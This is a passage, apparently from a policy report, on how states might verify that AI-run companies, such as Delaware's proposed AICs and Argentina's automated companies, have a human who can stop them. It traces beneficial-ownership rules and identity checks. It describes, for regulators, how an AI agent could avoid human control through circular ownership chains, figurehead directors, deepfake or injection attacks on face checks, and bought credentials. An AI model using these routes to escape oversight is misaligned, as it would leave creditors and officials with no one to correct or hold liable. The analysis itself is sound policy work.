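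The manager is an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". It runs the business and can bind the company. One clause presumes that the agent intended its actions and the consequences a prudent human would have foreseen, so a claimant does not have to argue about whether software can intend anything.

The member keeps the most important powers of control. It chooses the agent, may change the agent's structure and training, may read every record, and may dissolve the company at any time. If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days. Every applicant must also swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent. An AIC's member can therefore stop the company, but whether a human can do so depends on who controls the member.

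The draft only partly prevents this. An AIC may not be a member of another AIC, so nobody can stack them or have two of them own each other. An AIC without a member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change that, so Bayern's fourth step fails for the AIC itself. But no clause prevents the member from being an ordinary LLC that has no human controller. The wording might even allow an AIC to buy the LLC that owns it, so that the two own each other. If they found out, the committee could reject an applicant that seemed to be planning this, and the state could suspend an AIC that did it.

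Several humans must still be reachable. The member needs a representative, a human who acts on its behalf and who consents to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts by accepting the appointment. The representative isn't liable for the company's debts merely for holding the post. The AIC also needs a registered agent, a firm that receives legal papers for companies. That firm must serve more than 50 other entities and keep a real office in the state, not just a mail-forwarding address, where a human officer, director or managing agent is generally present during business hours. Someone who brings a court order to that office will find a person who knows how to reach the representative but may know nothing else about the company.

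The rules on records are more useful to an investigator. The AI manager and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. The member must keep the records of the business for at least two years after its participation ends and show them to the sandbox's administrator on request. The definition of a record includes everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. Officials would need these logs to learn who makes the company's decisions, but they would learn less from them about instructions that somebody gave the agent through a channel the logs do not cover.

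An AIC must hold cash, or something close to cash, at least equal to a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum. The draft does not specify the amount. If the minimum were 50,000 dollars, an AIC that owed 200,000 would need assets of more than 250,000, including at least 50,000 in cash or near-cash. If its assets then fell to 230,000, the member would have to put in more than 20,000 to restore the margin. A creditor can enforce this obligation. Taken literally, the rule could make the member cover losses well beyond its first contribution, which is hard to reconcile with another clause that makes the company alone liable for its debts. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised themselves, but a member that has since emptied its accounts could contribute little further capital.

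An AIC could deal only with other entities during its test. It might supply lamps to a hotel chain, for example, but not to an individual customer. Before dealing with anyone, it must disclose who its member is, that liability shields apply, that Delaware does not endorse it, and when the test will end. Each test may last up to 24 months, and the whole programme may last up to 30 months.

### The humans behind the member

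The draft does not require an applicant to name the humans who own or control the member. The certificate of formation gives the name of the member, which could be "Blue Door Holdings LLC", and the name and address of the registered agent. It cannot include anything beyond a short prescribed list. The registered agent receives the member representative's name, but the certificate omits it. The application to the sandbox must identify a human point of contact and disclose convictions and regulatory proceedings that concern the applicant's "key personnel", but key personnel need not own or control anything.

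Officials could fill this gap without a new law. The committee may add requirements for applicants and demand any other information it wants, and the Secretary of State may make rules on how registered agents verify the people they deal with. Because the committee includes the Attorney General, it would probably want to know who owned Blue Door Holdings. But a verifying state could not tell from the letters AIC on a certificate whether anyone had found out.

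Even if the committee did ask, the answer would be confidential, because records that applicants and participants submit are not public records under the draft. The committee and its administrator may disclose them to a foreign authority that regulates or supervises the participant's activities, and the committee may make agreements with foreign regulators, but neither is required. The file would still be better than what most company registers can offer, because it would contain a plan for shutting the agent down and could contain the agent's own logs.

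When Quinn wrote on 19 November 2026, the proposal was still a draft and no one had introduced a bill in the General Assembly. The local news site Spotlight Delaware had already reported that a bill would likely be introduced in 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### Argentina's automated companies

The Argentine bill has attracted more attention than Delaware's and is in some ways less radical. Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) devotes one short article, Article 14, to automated companies. A company of any type counts as automated if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other "human resources" for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles of incorporation and include "Automatizada" in its name, and it is liable with its own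 assets for damage its systems cause.

The definition depends on staffing, which is a poor guide to whether humans control a company. Andon Market would not qualify because, as Quinn reports, the AI agent that manages it hires employees. A vending business whose owner makes every decision might qualify if it had no employees and software handled the restocking orders. An AI agent with full control of Harbour Lamps could keep the company outside the definition by employing one person to pack boxes.

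Article 14 mentions no human director, representative or owner, but other articles of the bill restrict who can take part. A company consists of one or more persons who contribute to it, and the company's own articles must identify each of them as a human or a legal person. An AI agent is neither, so it cannot be a shareholder. This seems to conflict with The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), which summarizes the bill as allowing AI agents to own a company with no shareholders at all. The text does permit a company whose shareholders are all other companies, so Milei's claim that human shareholders are optional is accurate in that sense.

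Article 24 would let a single-shareholder company be the sole shareholder of another single-shareholder company. The article itself does not require the chain of ownership to end with a human. A ban on reciprocal shareholdings, which Argentina's present company law contains, would still stop two companies from owning each other outright, but a long chain of companies can hide the ultimate owner even if it is not circular.

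However, Articles 20 and 21 prohibit hidden partners, apparent partners and people who lend their names, and make all of them liable without limit. A pensioner who posed as the owner of Harbour Lamps for 100 euros a month would risk this liability, although the articles deal with partners and do not clearly cover a figurehead director. Article 3 also lets a court disregard the company's separate personality, without proof of fraudulent intent, when somebody uses the company to break the law or frustrate the rights of others. The court can then hold the shareholders or controllers liable, but it would have no human to hold liable if the company had no human controller.

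Argentine registry officials would have little room to add safeguards, because Article 2 bars registries from issuing resolutions that invalidate, restrict or condition what the law provides. A registrar who wanted proof that a human could stop an automated company would need to rely on some other law, whereas a Delaware committee could demand the names of a member's owners on its own authority.

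### More humans in the DAO than in the company

Articles 258 to 265 create a separate form, the decentralised autonomous operating company, whose shares are tokens and whose rules run on a blockchain or similar technology. Despite the name, Article 260 requires a management body made up of human beings, whose appointment and departure must appear in the public register. A promoter must also sign the founding document. If the organisation must register with the Financial Information Unit, Argentina's anti-money-laundering authority, one of its representatives becomes its compliance officer.

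The Next Web describes the promoter as having unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability ends once the company is properly registered, so a victim who comes forward two years later gets nothing from the promoter. The human administrators are still liable for their own intentional wrongdoing, abuse of powers and breaches of the law or the articles.

Two other rules would help a verifying state. Article 261 makes the founders explain how the code will ensure that only people who have passed identity checks can acquire tokens, and under Article 265 the company must dissolve if someone alters the code to remove those checks. It must also dissolve if the members permanently lose access to the code through no fault of their own. This last rule comes closest of any in these texts to requiring human control. Article 14 of the same bill has no such rule, so an automated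 company could keep trading after everyone had lost access to its code.

### What the Senate did with it

Sturzenegger defended the companies before a Senate committee on 24 June, arguing that there was no reason to think they would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until the committee took it up again on 11 August. The twelve invited speakers were sharply divided, according to the Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, thought the present act needed replacing but saw the bill as a way for the rich to avoid answering for anything. Matías Álvarez, the head of the Financial Information Unit, said the bill did not affect Argentina's compliance with international standards.

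Nine days later the government made a concession when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that an automated company would need somebody responsible for it. The new wording would reportedly require a responsible natural or legal person. Bullrich spoke of "responsables físicos", meaning natural persons, but she also explained that the management body should include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. A legal person can be a company, so one automated firm could be responsible for another unless the final text specifies who must be responsible for that company in turn. The change therefore does not support the conclusion in El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) that a fully automated company without human participation had been ruled out.

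In the latest news, from 29 August, Beraza (2026) reported in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that the government was still negotiating changes to find the votes. The bill was still in the Senate, and the Chamber of Deputies would have to consider it afterwards.

### A rival bill with a human in it

Marcela Pagano, a member of the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, has proposed an alternative, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. Its slogan promises companies in 24 hours "but without phantom companies". It also recognises automated companies and gives them limited liability. In return, every company must have at least one identifiable, responsible human who lives in Argentina. In an automated company, this person answers for the lawful operation of the system and for the company's duties towards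 the tax authorities, workers and consumers.

The sanction is well designed because it gives shareholders a strong reason to keep the post filled, which they would otherwise lack. If the post stays vacant for more than 30 days, limited liability is suspended for debts that arose during the vacancy, and the administrators and any shareholders who tolerated it must pay those debts personally. Suppose the responsible human at an Argentine Harbour Lamps resigns on 1 March and nobody replaces her until 1 June. A supplier who sold the company lampshades in April can claim against those shareholders, but they are not liable for bulbs the company bought in July, after the post was filled.

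SIMOSO is also stricter about owners. It defines a beneficial owner as any human who holds more than 10 per cent of the capital or votes, or who has effective control by any means, and it traces chains of companies and trusts to the human at the end. Automated companies must keep records from which an authority can reconstruct important automated decisions. A DAO that hides its owners loses limited liability. If it also has no human contact, the people who governed the code in practice or profited from it have unlimited liability.

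The responsible human closely resembles Knobel's "minimum human" and, like it, might have no control over the company. For example, a retired accountant in Córdoba could accept the post and pay the fines out of an allowance from the company without having a password or a vote. A verifying state would still have to find out whether she could stop the agent. SIMOSO is the only one of these texts that would extend its requirement for a human to foreign companies, though only to those that chose its simplified regime.

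### Bans on AI personhood

Several American states seem to have legislated in the opposite direction. In 2022 Idaho denied personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI. Judging by what else these laws exclude, the legislators were also worried about lawsuits on behalf of natural features such as rivers.

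These three laws would not affect Harbour Lamps, and neither would Harari's proposed worldwide ban. The laws would probably not stop Bayern's design either, because it depends on the LLC's personhood and gives the software none. They do confirm that an AI agent cannot be a shareholder in its own name, but none of them addresses who may manage a company.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go much further. Besides denying personhood to AI systems, it would bar them from owning property and from serving as a director, officer or manager of any company. This would cover the conduct that Dean Ball worried about and prevent anyone from forming a Delaware-style AIC in Ohio. It would have less effect on a Delaware AIC that traded in Ohio, because American courts generally leave a company's internal management to the law of the state that formed it. A company could presumably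 also satisfy the rule by appointing a human manager who copied out the agent's decisions.

### Who would sign up

Supporters of a special legal category for AI-run companies expect it to bring them into the open. According to The Next Web, Milei argues that a defined category makes such firms easier to regulate. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, make the same case for the American draft, arguing that a ban would fail and the activity would "migrate offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure". A recognisable legal form gives the courts a defendant and makes the agent's conduct traceable.

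Both writers have an interest in the answer. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company that leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Taxes and fees from companies bring Delaware more than two billion dollars, about a third of its revenue, and Spotlight Delaware quotes her describing a new form as "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". LoPucki's warning about governments that compete for registrations applies even if everyone acts in good faith, because officials in a state that relies partly on company fees will find it easier to see the merits of another kind of company.

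The category would attract some firms. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive is to test an autonomous business behind a liability shield, and compared it to any LLC. An AIC offers two things that an LLC does not. If the AIC had adequate capital at the time, a court cannot hold the member liable merely because the company was its instrument, or because agency law treats the company's acts as the member's own. The committee can also exempt participants from particular state rules. A large firm with money to lose and a reputation to protect might value both. There is also anecdotal evidence that honest founders choose where to incorporate based on company law. At the Senate hearing in Buenos Aires, the lawyer and entrepreneur Sebastián Heredia Querro complained that Argentine founders leave for places with laws like Delaware's.

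Someone with a reason to hide would find an AIC less attractive than an ordinary LLC. An AIC must state in its name that it is one, log its agent's every action, open the logs to inspection, keep its capital at the required level, pay 1,000 dollars a year and explain itself to a committee that includes the Attorney General. An ordinary LLC with a compliant member has none of these requirements and protects its owner well enough from ordinary debts. The Argentine category offers even less reason to declare, because Article 14 gives an automated company no privilege that other companies lack and sets no penalty for failing to declare.

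A verifying state would learn little from the absence of a label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 1,000 companies, of which 100 are AI-run, and that two of the 100 have no human controller. Once the category opens, 60 of the AI-run companies declare themselves. AI-run companies then make up about 4 per cent of the remaining 940, down from 10 per cent of all companies, so an unlabelled company is less likely than before to have an agent in charge. But if the two uncontrolled companies do not declare themselves, as one would expect, officials will be looking for two companies in 940 instead of two in 1,000.

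A legal category can do more if companies lose something by staying silent. The SIMOSO bill comes closest to this. Companies that register their critical algorithms would gain a presumption that their responsible human acted diligently, while those that abuse AI or conceal their owners could lose the corporate shield. The bill would also allow random audits of up to 5 per cent a year of the companies under its simplified regime. At the full 5 per cent, if every company ran the same risk each year, one with something to hide would have a 77 per cent chance of avoiding an audit for five years. The bill lets auditors concentrate on riskier sectors, which would improve the odds of auditing such a company, but they would first need some idea of which companies to suspect.

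## Tracing a company's owners to human beings

Officials with doubts about Harbour Lamps would not have to invent a way of looking for the humans behind it. Banks and company registers already do this under anti-money-laundering law, by following a company's shareholders upwards until they reach human beings. The people who designed this search wanted to catch criminals hiding behind companies, and they took for granted that there was somebody to catch. It usually has six steps:

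1. List the direct holders of the company's shares and votes, with the percentage that each one has.
2. If a holder is itself a company, get the list of its holders, and carry on until every line ends in a human being, a foundation, a trust or a dead end.
3. Multiply the percentages down each line, and add up the lines that lead to the same person.
4. Compare each person's total with the legal threshold, usually 25 per cent.
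5. Look for people who control the company in some other way, such as through a right to appoint its board.
6. If nobody has turned up, record the company's senior manager.

Tracing shareholdings is easy if every register along the way lists shareholders. Finding control by other means requires an investigator, because the evidence may be a side letter or a marriage. Recording the senior manager is only a fallback, but of the three methods it can most hinder a search for companies with no human controller.

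### Sixty per cent of fifty per cent

Suppose Harbour Lamps belongs to three shareholders instead of a foundation. Pier Holdings has 50 per cent, Quay Investments has 30 and Ana has 20. Ines owns 60 per cent of Pier, and Walter owns the other 40. Walter also owns 30 per cent of Quay, and Bruno owns the other 70.

| Person | Calculation | Share of Harbour Lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60% × 50% | 30% |
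| Walter | (40% × 50%) + (30% × 30%) | 29% |
| Bruno | 70% × 30% | 21% |
| Ana | Direct holding | 20% |

The threshold in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, is 25 per cent or more. Ines and Walter are therefore beneficial owners, although Walter reaches 25 per cent only when his two routes are added together. Bruno's 21 per cent falls short, but he is a beneficial owner under Article 54 because he controls Quay by owning more than half of it, and Quay's stake in Harbour Lamps is above the threshold. This result is sensible, because Bruno alone decides how Quay casts 30 per cent of the votes, while the 21 per cent measures only his share of the money. Ana is not a beneficial owner unless she has some other kind of control.

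Walter might be left off the list despite his 29 per cent. Under the regulation, companies must multiply and add "unless Article 54 applies", and it does apply here, because it is the article that brings in Bruno. According to a recital (part of the regulation's explanatory preamble), companies should check for ownership and for control of the direct shareholder at the same time. That would keep Walter on the list, but a company that wanted to leave him off could cite the "unless" clause.

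Multiplication is new to some countries. The older EU directive was unclear enough that someone asked the EBA, the EU's banking authority, whether to use it. According to Deloitte Legal, German practice requires a holding of more than 50 per cent at each level and does not allow multiplication, so Walter would not count. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* calls the new method a significant change.

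British law treats a person with a majority stake in a company as holding everything that company holds, so it doesn't multiply the percentages either. If Harbour Lamps were British, Ines would count as holding all of Pier's 50 per cent and Bruno all of Quay's 30, while Walter would have nothing to report. If Pier were British too, the entry for Harbour Lamps would name Pier, and an official would have to look up Pier's own entry to find Ines.

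Small differences in wording can also matter. The British threshold is *more than* 25 per cent, so if four siblings each own exactly a quarter of a company, their shares alone don't put any of them on the British register, though all four are beneficial owners under the EU regulation. Neither rule covers five friends with 20 per cent each. For types of company that carry a higher risk of money laundering, the Commission can lower the EU threshold, generally to 15 per cent or less, which would cover all five friends. It has until July 2029 to decide which types qualify.

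Multiplying ownership percentages doesn't work for the Harbour Lamps that belongs to a foundation, because a foundation has no shares. The European Union treats the foundation's beneficial owners as the company's beneficial owners also. If one of Bayern's LLCs without members had a seat on the foundation's board, tracing that board member would lead to no human being, but the form would still name the founder.

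### Companies that own each other

Circular ownership, in which companies own one another, can make the arithmetic fail altogether. Suppose Ana owns 10 per cent of Harbour Lamps and a company called Lantern owns the other 90, while Harbour Lamps owns all of Lantern. Ana's stake in Harbour Lamps also gives her 10 per cent of Lantern, and Lantern's 90 per cent stake in Harbour Lamps then adds 9 per cent to her total. Repeating the calculation adds 8.1 per cent, then 7.29, and so on.

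An official who went round once would credit Ana with 19 per cent and leave her off the register. An official who went round twice would get 27.1 per cent and put her on it. The EU's instruction to multiply and add does not specify when to stop. If nobody ever stopped, the total would approach 100 per cent, as a little algebra confirms. If *s* is Ana's ultimate share, then

*s* = 10% + (90% × *s*)

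and so *s* = 100%. This is reasonable as a statement about value, since no other human has a claim on either company. It is badly wrong about control. Lantern casts 90 per cent of the votes at Harbour Lamps' general meeting, and whoever manages Harbour Lamps can decide how Lantern votes. If an AI agent manages both companies, it can outvote Ana on everything, including a motion to replace it.

If Ana gives her shares to Lantern, the equation becomes *s* = *s*, which holds for any person and any value of *s*, so it identifies nobody. John's two companies in the Tax Justice Network's example and the two LLCs in Bayern's second design are in this position. If a pensioner then acquires just one share in a thousand, the same calculation makes her the ultimate owner of the whole company, and a careless official might conclude that a human had always controlled it.

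Company law prevents some of these loops. Britain generally forbids a subsidiary to hold shares in its parent, and Argentina restricts reciprocal holdings. A loop that runs through several countries is harder to stop, because each register may show only one link. Software can detect a loop by checking whether a company appears twice in the chain, but only if it has shareholder data for every level.

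Once officials have found a closed loop of ownership, they should stop searching the share registers and look for whoever operates the bank accounts. In an AI-run company, they may find only an agent's login details, and would then have to ask who can cancel them. Knobel suggests in ACAMS Today that his "minimum human" requirement would also reduce the older problem of circular ownership. He wants the human's presence checked whenever a company is formed or changes hands, since an AI agent could otherwise buy a shelf company that had already passed the check.

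### When the search finds nobody

FATF's instructions to banks have three stages. A bank first identifies anyone with a controlling ownership interest. If there is no such person, or the bank doubts that the owner has control, it looks for people who control the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it identifies the human who serves as senior managing official.

This does little harm for a cooperative with 500 members. No member has a large stake, the bank needs someone to deal with, and the manager is the obvious choice. An AI-run company also has to name a manager on the form, though its real manager may be software. If Clara is its figurehead director, her name goes on the form. The search found no human owner or controller, but anyone who glances at the result will see a human name and probably be reassured.

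The EU's older directive made this worse by including senior managers, as a last resort, in its definition of a beneficial owner. German lawyers call such a manager a "fictitious" beneficial owner. The EU's new regulation drops this treatment, stating in a recital that "the senior managing officials are not the beneficial owners". Under the accompanying 2024 directive, when a company finds no beneficial owner, the central register must hold its statement saying so as well as its managers' details. Officials can therefore tell a manager from an owner if they read the whole entry, but not if they receive only a list of names.

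The company must also keep records of its search. According to the regulation's preamble, difficulty in getting information does not justify naming a manager instead of an owner, and authorities may ask for board minutes, partnership agreements, trust deeds and evidence of informal arrangements. These records are more useful to a verifying state than the name the company reports, because they should show which companies the search went through and where it stopped.

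Parts of the EU text fit AI-run companies badly. It defines senior managing officials as natural persons who are executive members of the management body or are otherwise responsible for running the company day to day. A company whose only manager is an AI agent, as in Delaware's draft, might have none, and the regulation has no separate procedure for that case. A blank entry would strongly suggest that officials should look more closely, but an online form with a compulsory field may not accept one, and a company could cheaply hire a figurehead to name instead.

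The preamble also accepts that some entities evidently have no beneficial owner because of their form, such as those that have no ownership interests or those that nobody can ultimately control by other means. Such a company may cite its form as the justification. This passage was probably meant for associations and similar bodies. However, the rules on beneficial ownership require companies to look for a controller but not to have one, and the passage, read literally, would let a company with no human controller lawfully file its form as the explanation.

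A verifying state that relies on foreign registers should therefore record why each person is listed. Ines is listed because of her shares and Bruno because he controls a shareholder, while Clara would be listed only because no one like them had been found. A certificate that called all three "beneficial owners" would hide these reasons, which are what the officials most wanted to know.

### The rules in late 2026

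Each of the main sets of rules has changed since 2022, and the United States has reversed course.

| | Ownership threshold | How indirect shares count | If nobody qualifies through ownership or other control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | No higher than 25% | Left to each country | Identify the senior manager |
| EU, from July 2027 | 25% or more | Multiply and add, and check who controls each shareholder | Statement, reasons and managers' details |
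| UK | More than 25% | Majority stake at each level | Statement that nobody qualifies |
| US federal rule | 25% or more | Direct and indirect holdings | Should not arise, because a senior officer always qualifies |

FATF's Recommendation 24 covers companies and other legal persons. Since its revision in March 2022, it has required countries to draw on several sources of ownership information. Companies must know their own beneficial owners, a public body must hold the information in a register or an equally efficient alternative, and banks and other professionals provide a further check. Recommendation 25, revised in February 2023, covers trusts and similar arrangements and makes trustees responsible for knowing who the parties are. If the trustee is an AI-run company, an AI agent in effect keeps the record of who controls the trust. FATF's amendment history also shows an update in June 2026,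 which revised Recommendation 6 to protect humanitarian aid from sanctions measures and left the ownership standards unchanged (FATF, 2026).

The EU regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, will require much more detail. A company will have to report each beneficial owner's date of birth, address, nationality and identity document number, and the kind and size of their interest. If there are other entities in the chain, it must describe the whole structure and the share held at each link, which an official could use to recalculate the ownership shares and spot a loop. The company must report changes within 28 days and check its information every year, so a firm that an agent formed, used and abandoned within a month might leave very little record. In January 2026 the Commission was still consulting on the format for these filings, according to the Cyprus Chamber of Commerce and Industry's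 *Public Consultation of the European Commission* (2026).

Under the text on EUR-Lex, a company from outside the EU will also have to file if it buys real estate there, wins a public contract or buys certain expensive vehicles, boats or aircraft. It will also have to file if it becomes a customer of a bank or another business with anti-money-laundering duties, but only where an official risk assessment has found a medium-high or high risk. Suppose the verifying state is an EU member and Harbour Lamps is from outside the EU. Harbour Lamps would not have to file to lease a warehouse, and might not have to file to open a bank account. If it bought the warehouse, it would have to file before completing the purchase and keep the information current for as long as it owned the building. Foreign companies that already own property in the EU have until 10 January 2028 to file, unless they bought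 it before 2014.

This is the most useful of the new rules for a verifying state, because its officials could get the evidence at home instead of depending on a foreign register, though they would still depend on the company's own account of itself.

Britain has kept a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. For years Companies House, the registrar, had to accept almost any properly completed form. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it powers, effective from March 2024, to question and reject filings. Identity checks on new directors and controllers became compulsory in November 2025, with a year's transition for existing ones. A company that finds no qualifying person must state that and cannot list a senior manager instead. Its directors appear separately. This is better for detecting companies with no human controller, because the register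 never substitutes a manager for a missing owner.

The United States, by contrast, has narrowed its reporting requirements. Resnikoff and colleagues recount that the Corporate Transparency Act first required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners. An interim rule of March 2025, which a final rule made permanent in August 2026, limited the requirement to about 20,000 foreign companies and exempted them from reporting American owners. A foreign company wholly owned by an American may therefore have no owner to report, and its filing could look the same as that of a company with no owner.

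FinCEN will also delete most of the data it already holds. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, this covers information about anyone FinCEN reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because the entry is linked to an American passport or driving licence. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn both rules and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The states complain that the exemption covers 99.9 per cent of businesses and that FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The exemption remains in force for now, but American companies may have to report again if the states win.

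A verifying state that asks about a Delaware LLC will thus find no federal record of its owners, even if the LLC owns one of Delaware's proposed AI companies. Banks are a better source for now, because American banks still collect ownership information when a company opens an account. FinCEN must also revise the rule that requires them to do so, though it calls the collection of this information an important control.

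### What the registers contain

Britain's register has had the closest outside scrutiny, because anyone can download it. *The Companies We Keep*, a 2018 report by the campaign group Global Witness, analyzed the register's data on more than four million companies. Over 300,000 of them declared that they had no beneficial owner, and several hundred appeared to own themselves through circular chains of ownership. Thousands of the listed owners had recorded birth dates that made them less than two years old.

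Most of the infants were surely typing errors, and many of the companies without an owner must have had widely spread shares. Even if a hundred of those 300,000 companies had no human controller, an official would have to examine 3,000 companies on average to find each one. The loops are a much better lead, since there are few of them and they are hard to create by accident.

The analysis could catch only entries that looked implausible. If an AI agent had registered Harbour Lamps under the name of a 47-year-old accountant at a real address, the entry would have passed. The results are also weak evidence about the register today, because Companies House can now reject suspicious filings, which it could not do in 2018.

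A separate British register covers foreign entities that own land. *Catch Me If You Can*, a 2023 study by Arun Advani and colleagues, found that information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for about seven in ten properties held through overseas shell companies. Trusts were the most common reason. The companies had often obeyed the law, which at the time kept details of trusts confidential. Such gaps hinder journalists more than they hinder a verifying state that can ask the British authorities for the confidential information.

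Elsewhere outsiders can check even less. Knobel reports in ACAMS Today that only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in the Tax Justice Network's 2025 index of financial secrecy had public registers of beneficial owners. Court rulings have closed some registers that used to be public. Knobel thinks companies with no humans may already exist unnoticed, since nobody is looking for them. This is possible, but Knobel is pointing to a lack of evidence, which gives no indication of how many there might be.

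FATF's own evaluations are discouraging. FATF rates countries separately on whether they have the right laws and whether those laws work. In April 2022 it reported that 52 per cent of the countries assessed had the necessary laws and structures for beneficial ownership, but only 9 per cent were getting good enough results. Those assessments predate the stricter version of Recommendation 24. Newer ones are coming in, including reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore that FATF adopted in February (FATF, 2026).

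The ratings measure whether the authorities can find out who owns a company by any means, so a country can rate well even if its register is unreliable. Britain received the second-highest of four effectiveness ratings in 2018, the year Global Witness found toddlers on its register, but British police could also get information from banks, tax records and company agents. The United States received the lowest rating in 2016. FATF raised the country's mark for its legal framework in 2024, after the Corporate Transparency Act took effect, but within a year the government had exempted nearly every company the act covered. Before relying on another country's rating, a verifying state would have to check whether the law behind it was still in force.

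No FATF rating measures how well a country can establish that a company has *no* human controller. A country might be excellent at finding drug traffickers behind shell companies but have no experience with cases where the search leads to a server instead of a person. Its skill would still help, because a verifying state can be more confident that no one is hidden if competent investigators have searched and found no one. In a country with poor records, a failed search is little evidence that the company has no human controller.

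### Buying a company by email

Incorporation agents form many companies on behalf of customers, and often supply an address and directors too. Under FATF's standards, these agents should establish who their customers are. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do in a field experiment published as *Global Shell Games*. The researchers posed as international consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries, asking for help setting up a confidential company.

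They varied the emails at random. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. Other versions hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned FATF's rules or the penalties for breaking them, or included an offer to pay extra for less paperwork. The researchers recorded whether the agents who replied asked for certified identity documents, uncertified copies or nothing.

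In 48 per cent of replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity documents. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Customers who seemed to be terrorists or corrupt officials got fewer replies, but the agents who replied to them were often no stricter. Mentioning the rules made no difference, even when the email also mentioned penalties. When the email offered extra money, agents asked for certified documents much less often.

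The consultants did not exist, so the experiment came close to testing what would happen if an AI agent invented a customer and asked for a company. An agent can also write to as many firms as it likes, and the least careful firm matters far more to a determined customer than the average one. If each firm that replied had an independent 22 per cent chance of asking for no documents, five replies would give a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one such firm, and ten would give 92 per cent.

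These figures may not apply directly to 2026, because the researchers sent their emails in the early 2010s, before the recent changes to FATF's standards and to British law. They also did not buy the companies, and some agents might have asked for a passport before taking payment. But the researchers counted a request for documents as success and did not test whether the agent would have noticed a forgery, so someone with a convincing fake passport would have done better than the figures suggest. The same researchers later extended the approach to banks in *Banking Bad?*, so that experiment was not a straightforward repeat.

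The experiment raises doubts about Knobel's proposal that licensed professionals could confirm that a human is present. He reasons in ACAMS Today that regulated professionals have something to lose. The agents in the experiment did too, at least in countries that enforced the rules, yet reminding them of the penalties did not make them more careful. They may have thought they were unlikely to be caught. A licensing scheme would be more likely to work if inspectors regularly posed as customers, as the researchers did, and took licences away from firms willing to form companies for customers they had not identified.

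## Confirming that the named humans exist and act for the company

Suppose the registers name Clara as both director and owner of Harbour Lamps. The officials still have only a name that somebody typed into a form. They need to confirm that a living person called Clara exists and that they are dealing with her, a check called identity proofing. They also need to confirm that she is authorized to act for the company, which a passport can't show.

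### From a passport to a login

When Clara proves her identity online, she usually goes through four steps:

1. She photographs her passport, or holds it against her phone so that an app can read the chip.
2. She takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares her face with the passport photo.
3. The service compares her details with state records, for example to learn whether the passport is still valid.
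4. The service ties the result to a login, a code or a cryptographic key, so that she doesn't have to repeat the other steps.

Generative AI has badly weakened checks that rely on a photograph of an identity document. Anyone can now generate a convincing picture of a passport page, including creases and a thumb at the edge. The characters at the bottom of the page include check digits, but these only catch misreadings, because the formula is public and a forger can calculate the correct digits. A birth date of 12 August 1974, written 740812, always gets a 2. The passport's chip is a much better safeguard. It holds the photo and personal details with a digital signature from the issuing state, and changing any of this data invalidates the signature. To forge a valid signature, a criminal would need the state's secret signing key or a flaw in the signature method. British driving licences have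 no chip, so a service that accepts them has to rely on the picture and state records.

An attacker can try to beat the face comparison by holding a mask or a screen up to the camera. He can also bypass the camera and feed generated video straight into the software, which is called an injection attack. Asking the user to blink or turn her head does little to stop this, because a generated face can do both. The software therefore has to establish that the pictures come from a real camera. Entrust, which sells identity checks, found in its 2026 Identity Fraud Report that deepfakes made up one in five fraud attempts against face checks, and that injection attacks had risen by 40 per cent in a year. But Entrust could count only the attempts it noticed, so its figures don't give the success rate, which would matter most to a verifying state.

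An official who talked to Clara on a video call might do no better than the software. In 2025 iProov, another seller of face checks, showed 2,000 British and American consumers a mix of real and generated images and video, and only 0.1 per cent of them judged every item correctly. Someone who misjudged one item in ten would fail that test and could still be useful as a checker, but a video call remains weak evidence that the person on screen is real.

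Making the software stricter would shut out more real people. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes a customer on a remote Scottish island whose health conditions made facial recognition unreliable and travel difficult. Companies House had to guide the customer through the process individually.

Generated media are least useful against state records, because generating images of an invented person does not add her to the passport office's database. It is easier to use a real person who is already in it. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that people in a community in Northern Ireland had sold their personal details over social media, and that criminals had then used the details to set up fraudulent companies. Someone who sells her details might also take a face check for a further fee, and she would pass because she is who she claims to be.

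Once the service has tied Clara's identity to a login, anyone who has the login, including an AI agent, can act as Clara without faking her face.

### Britain's first year of compulsory checks

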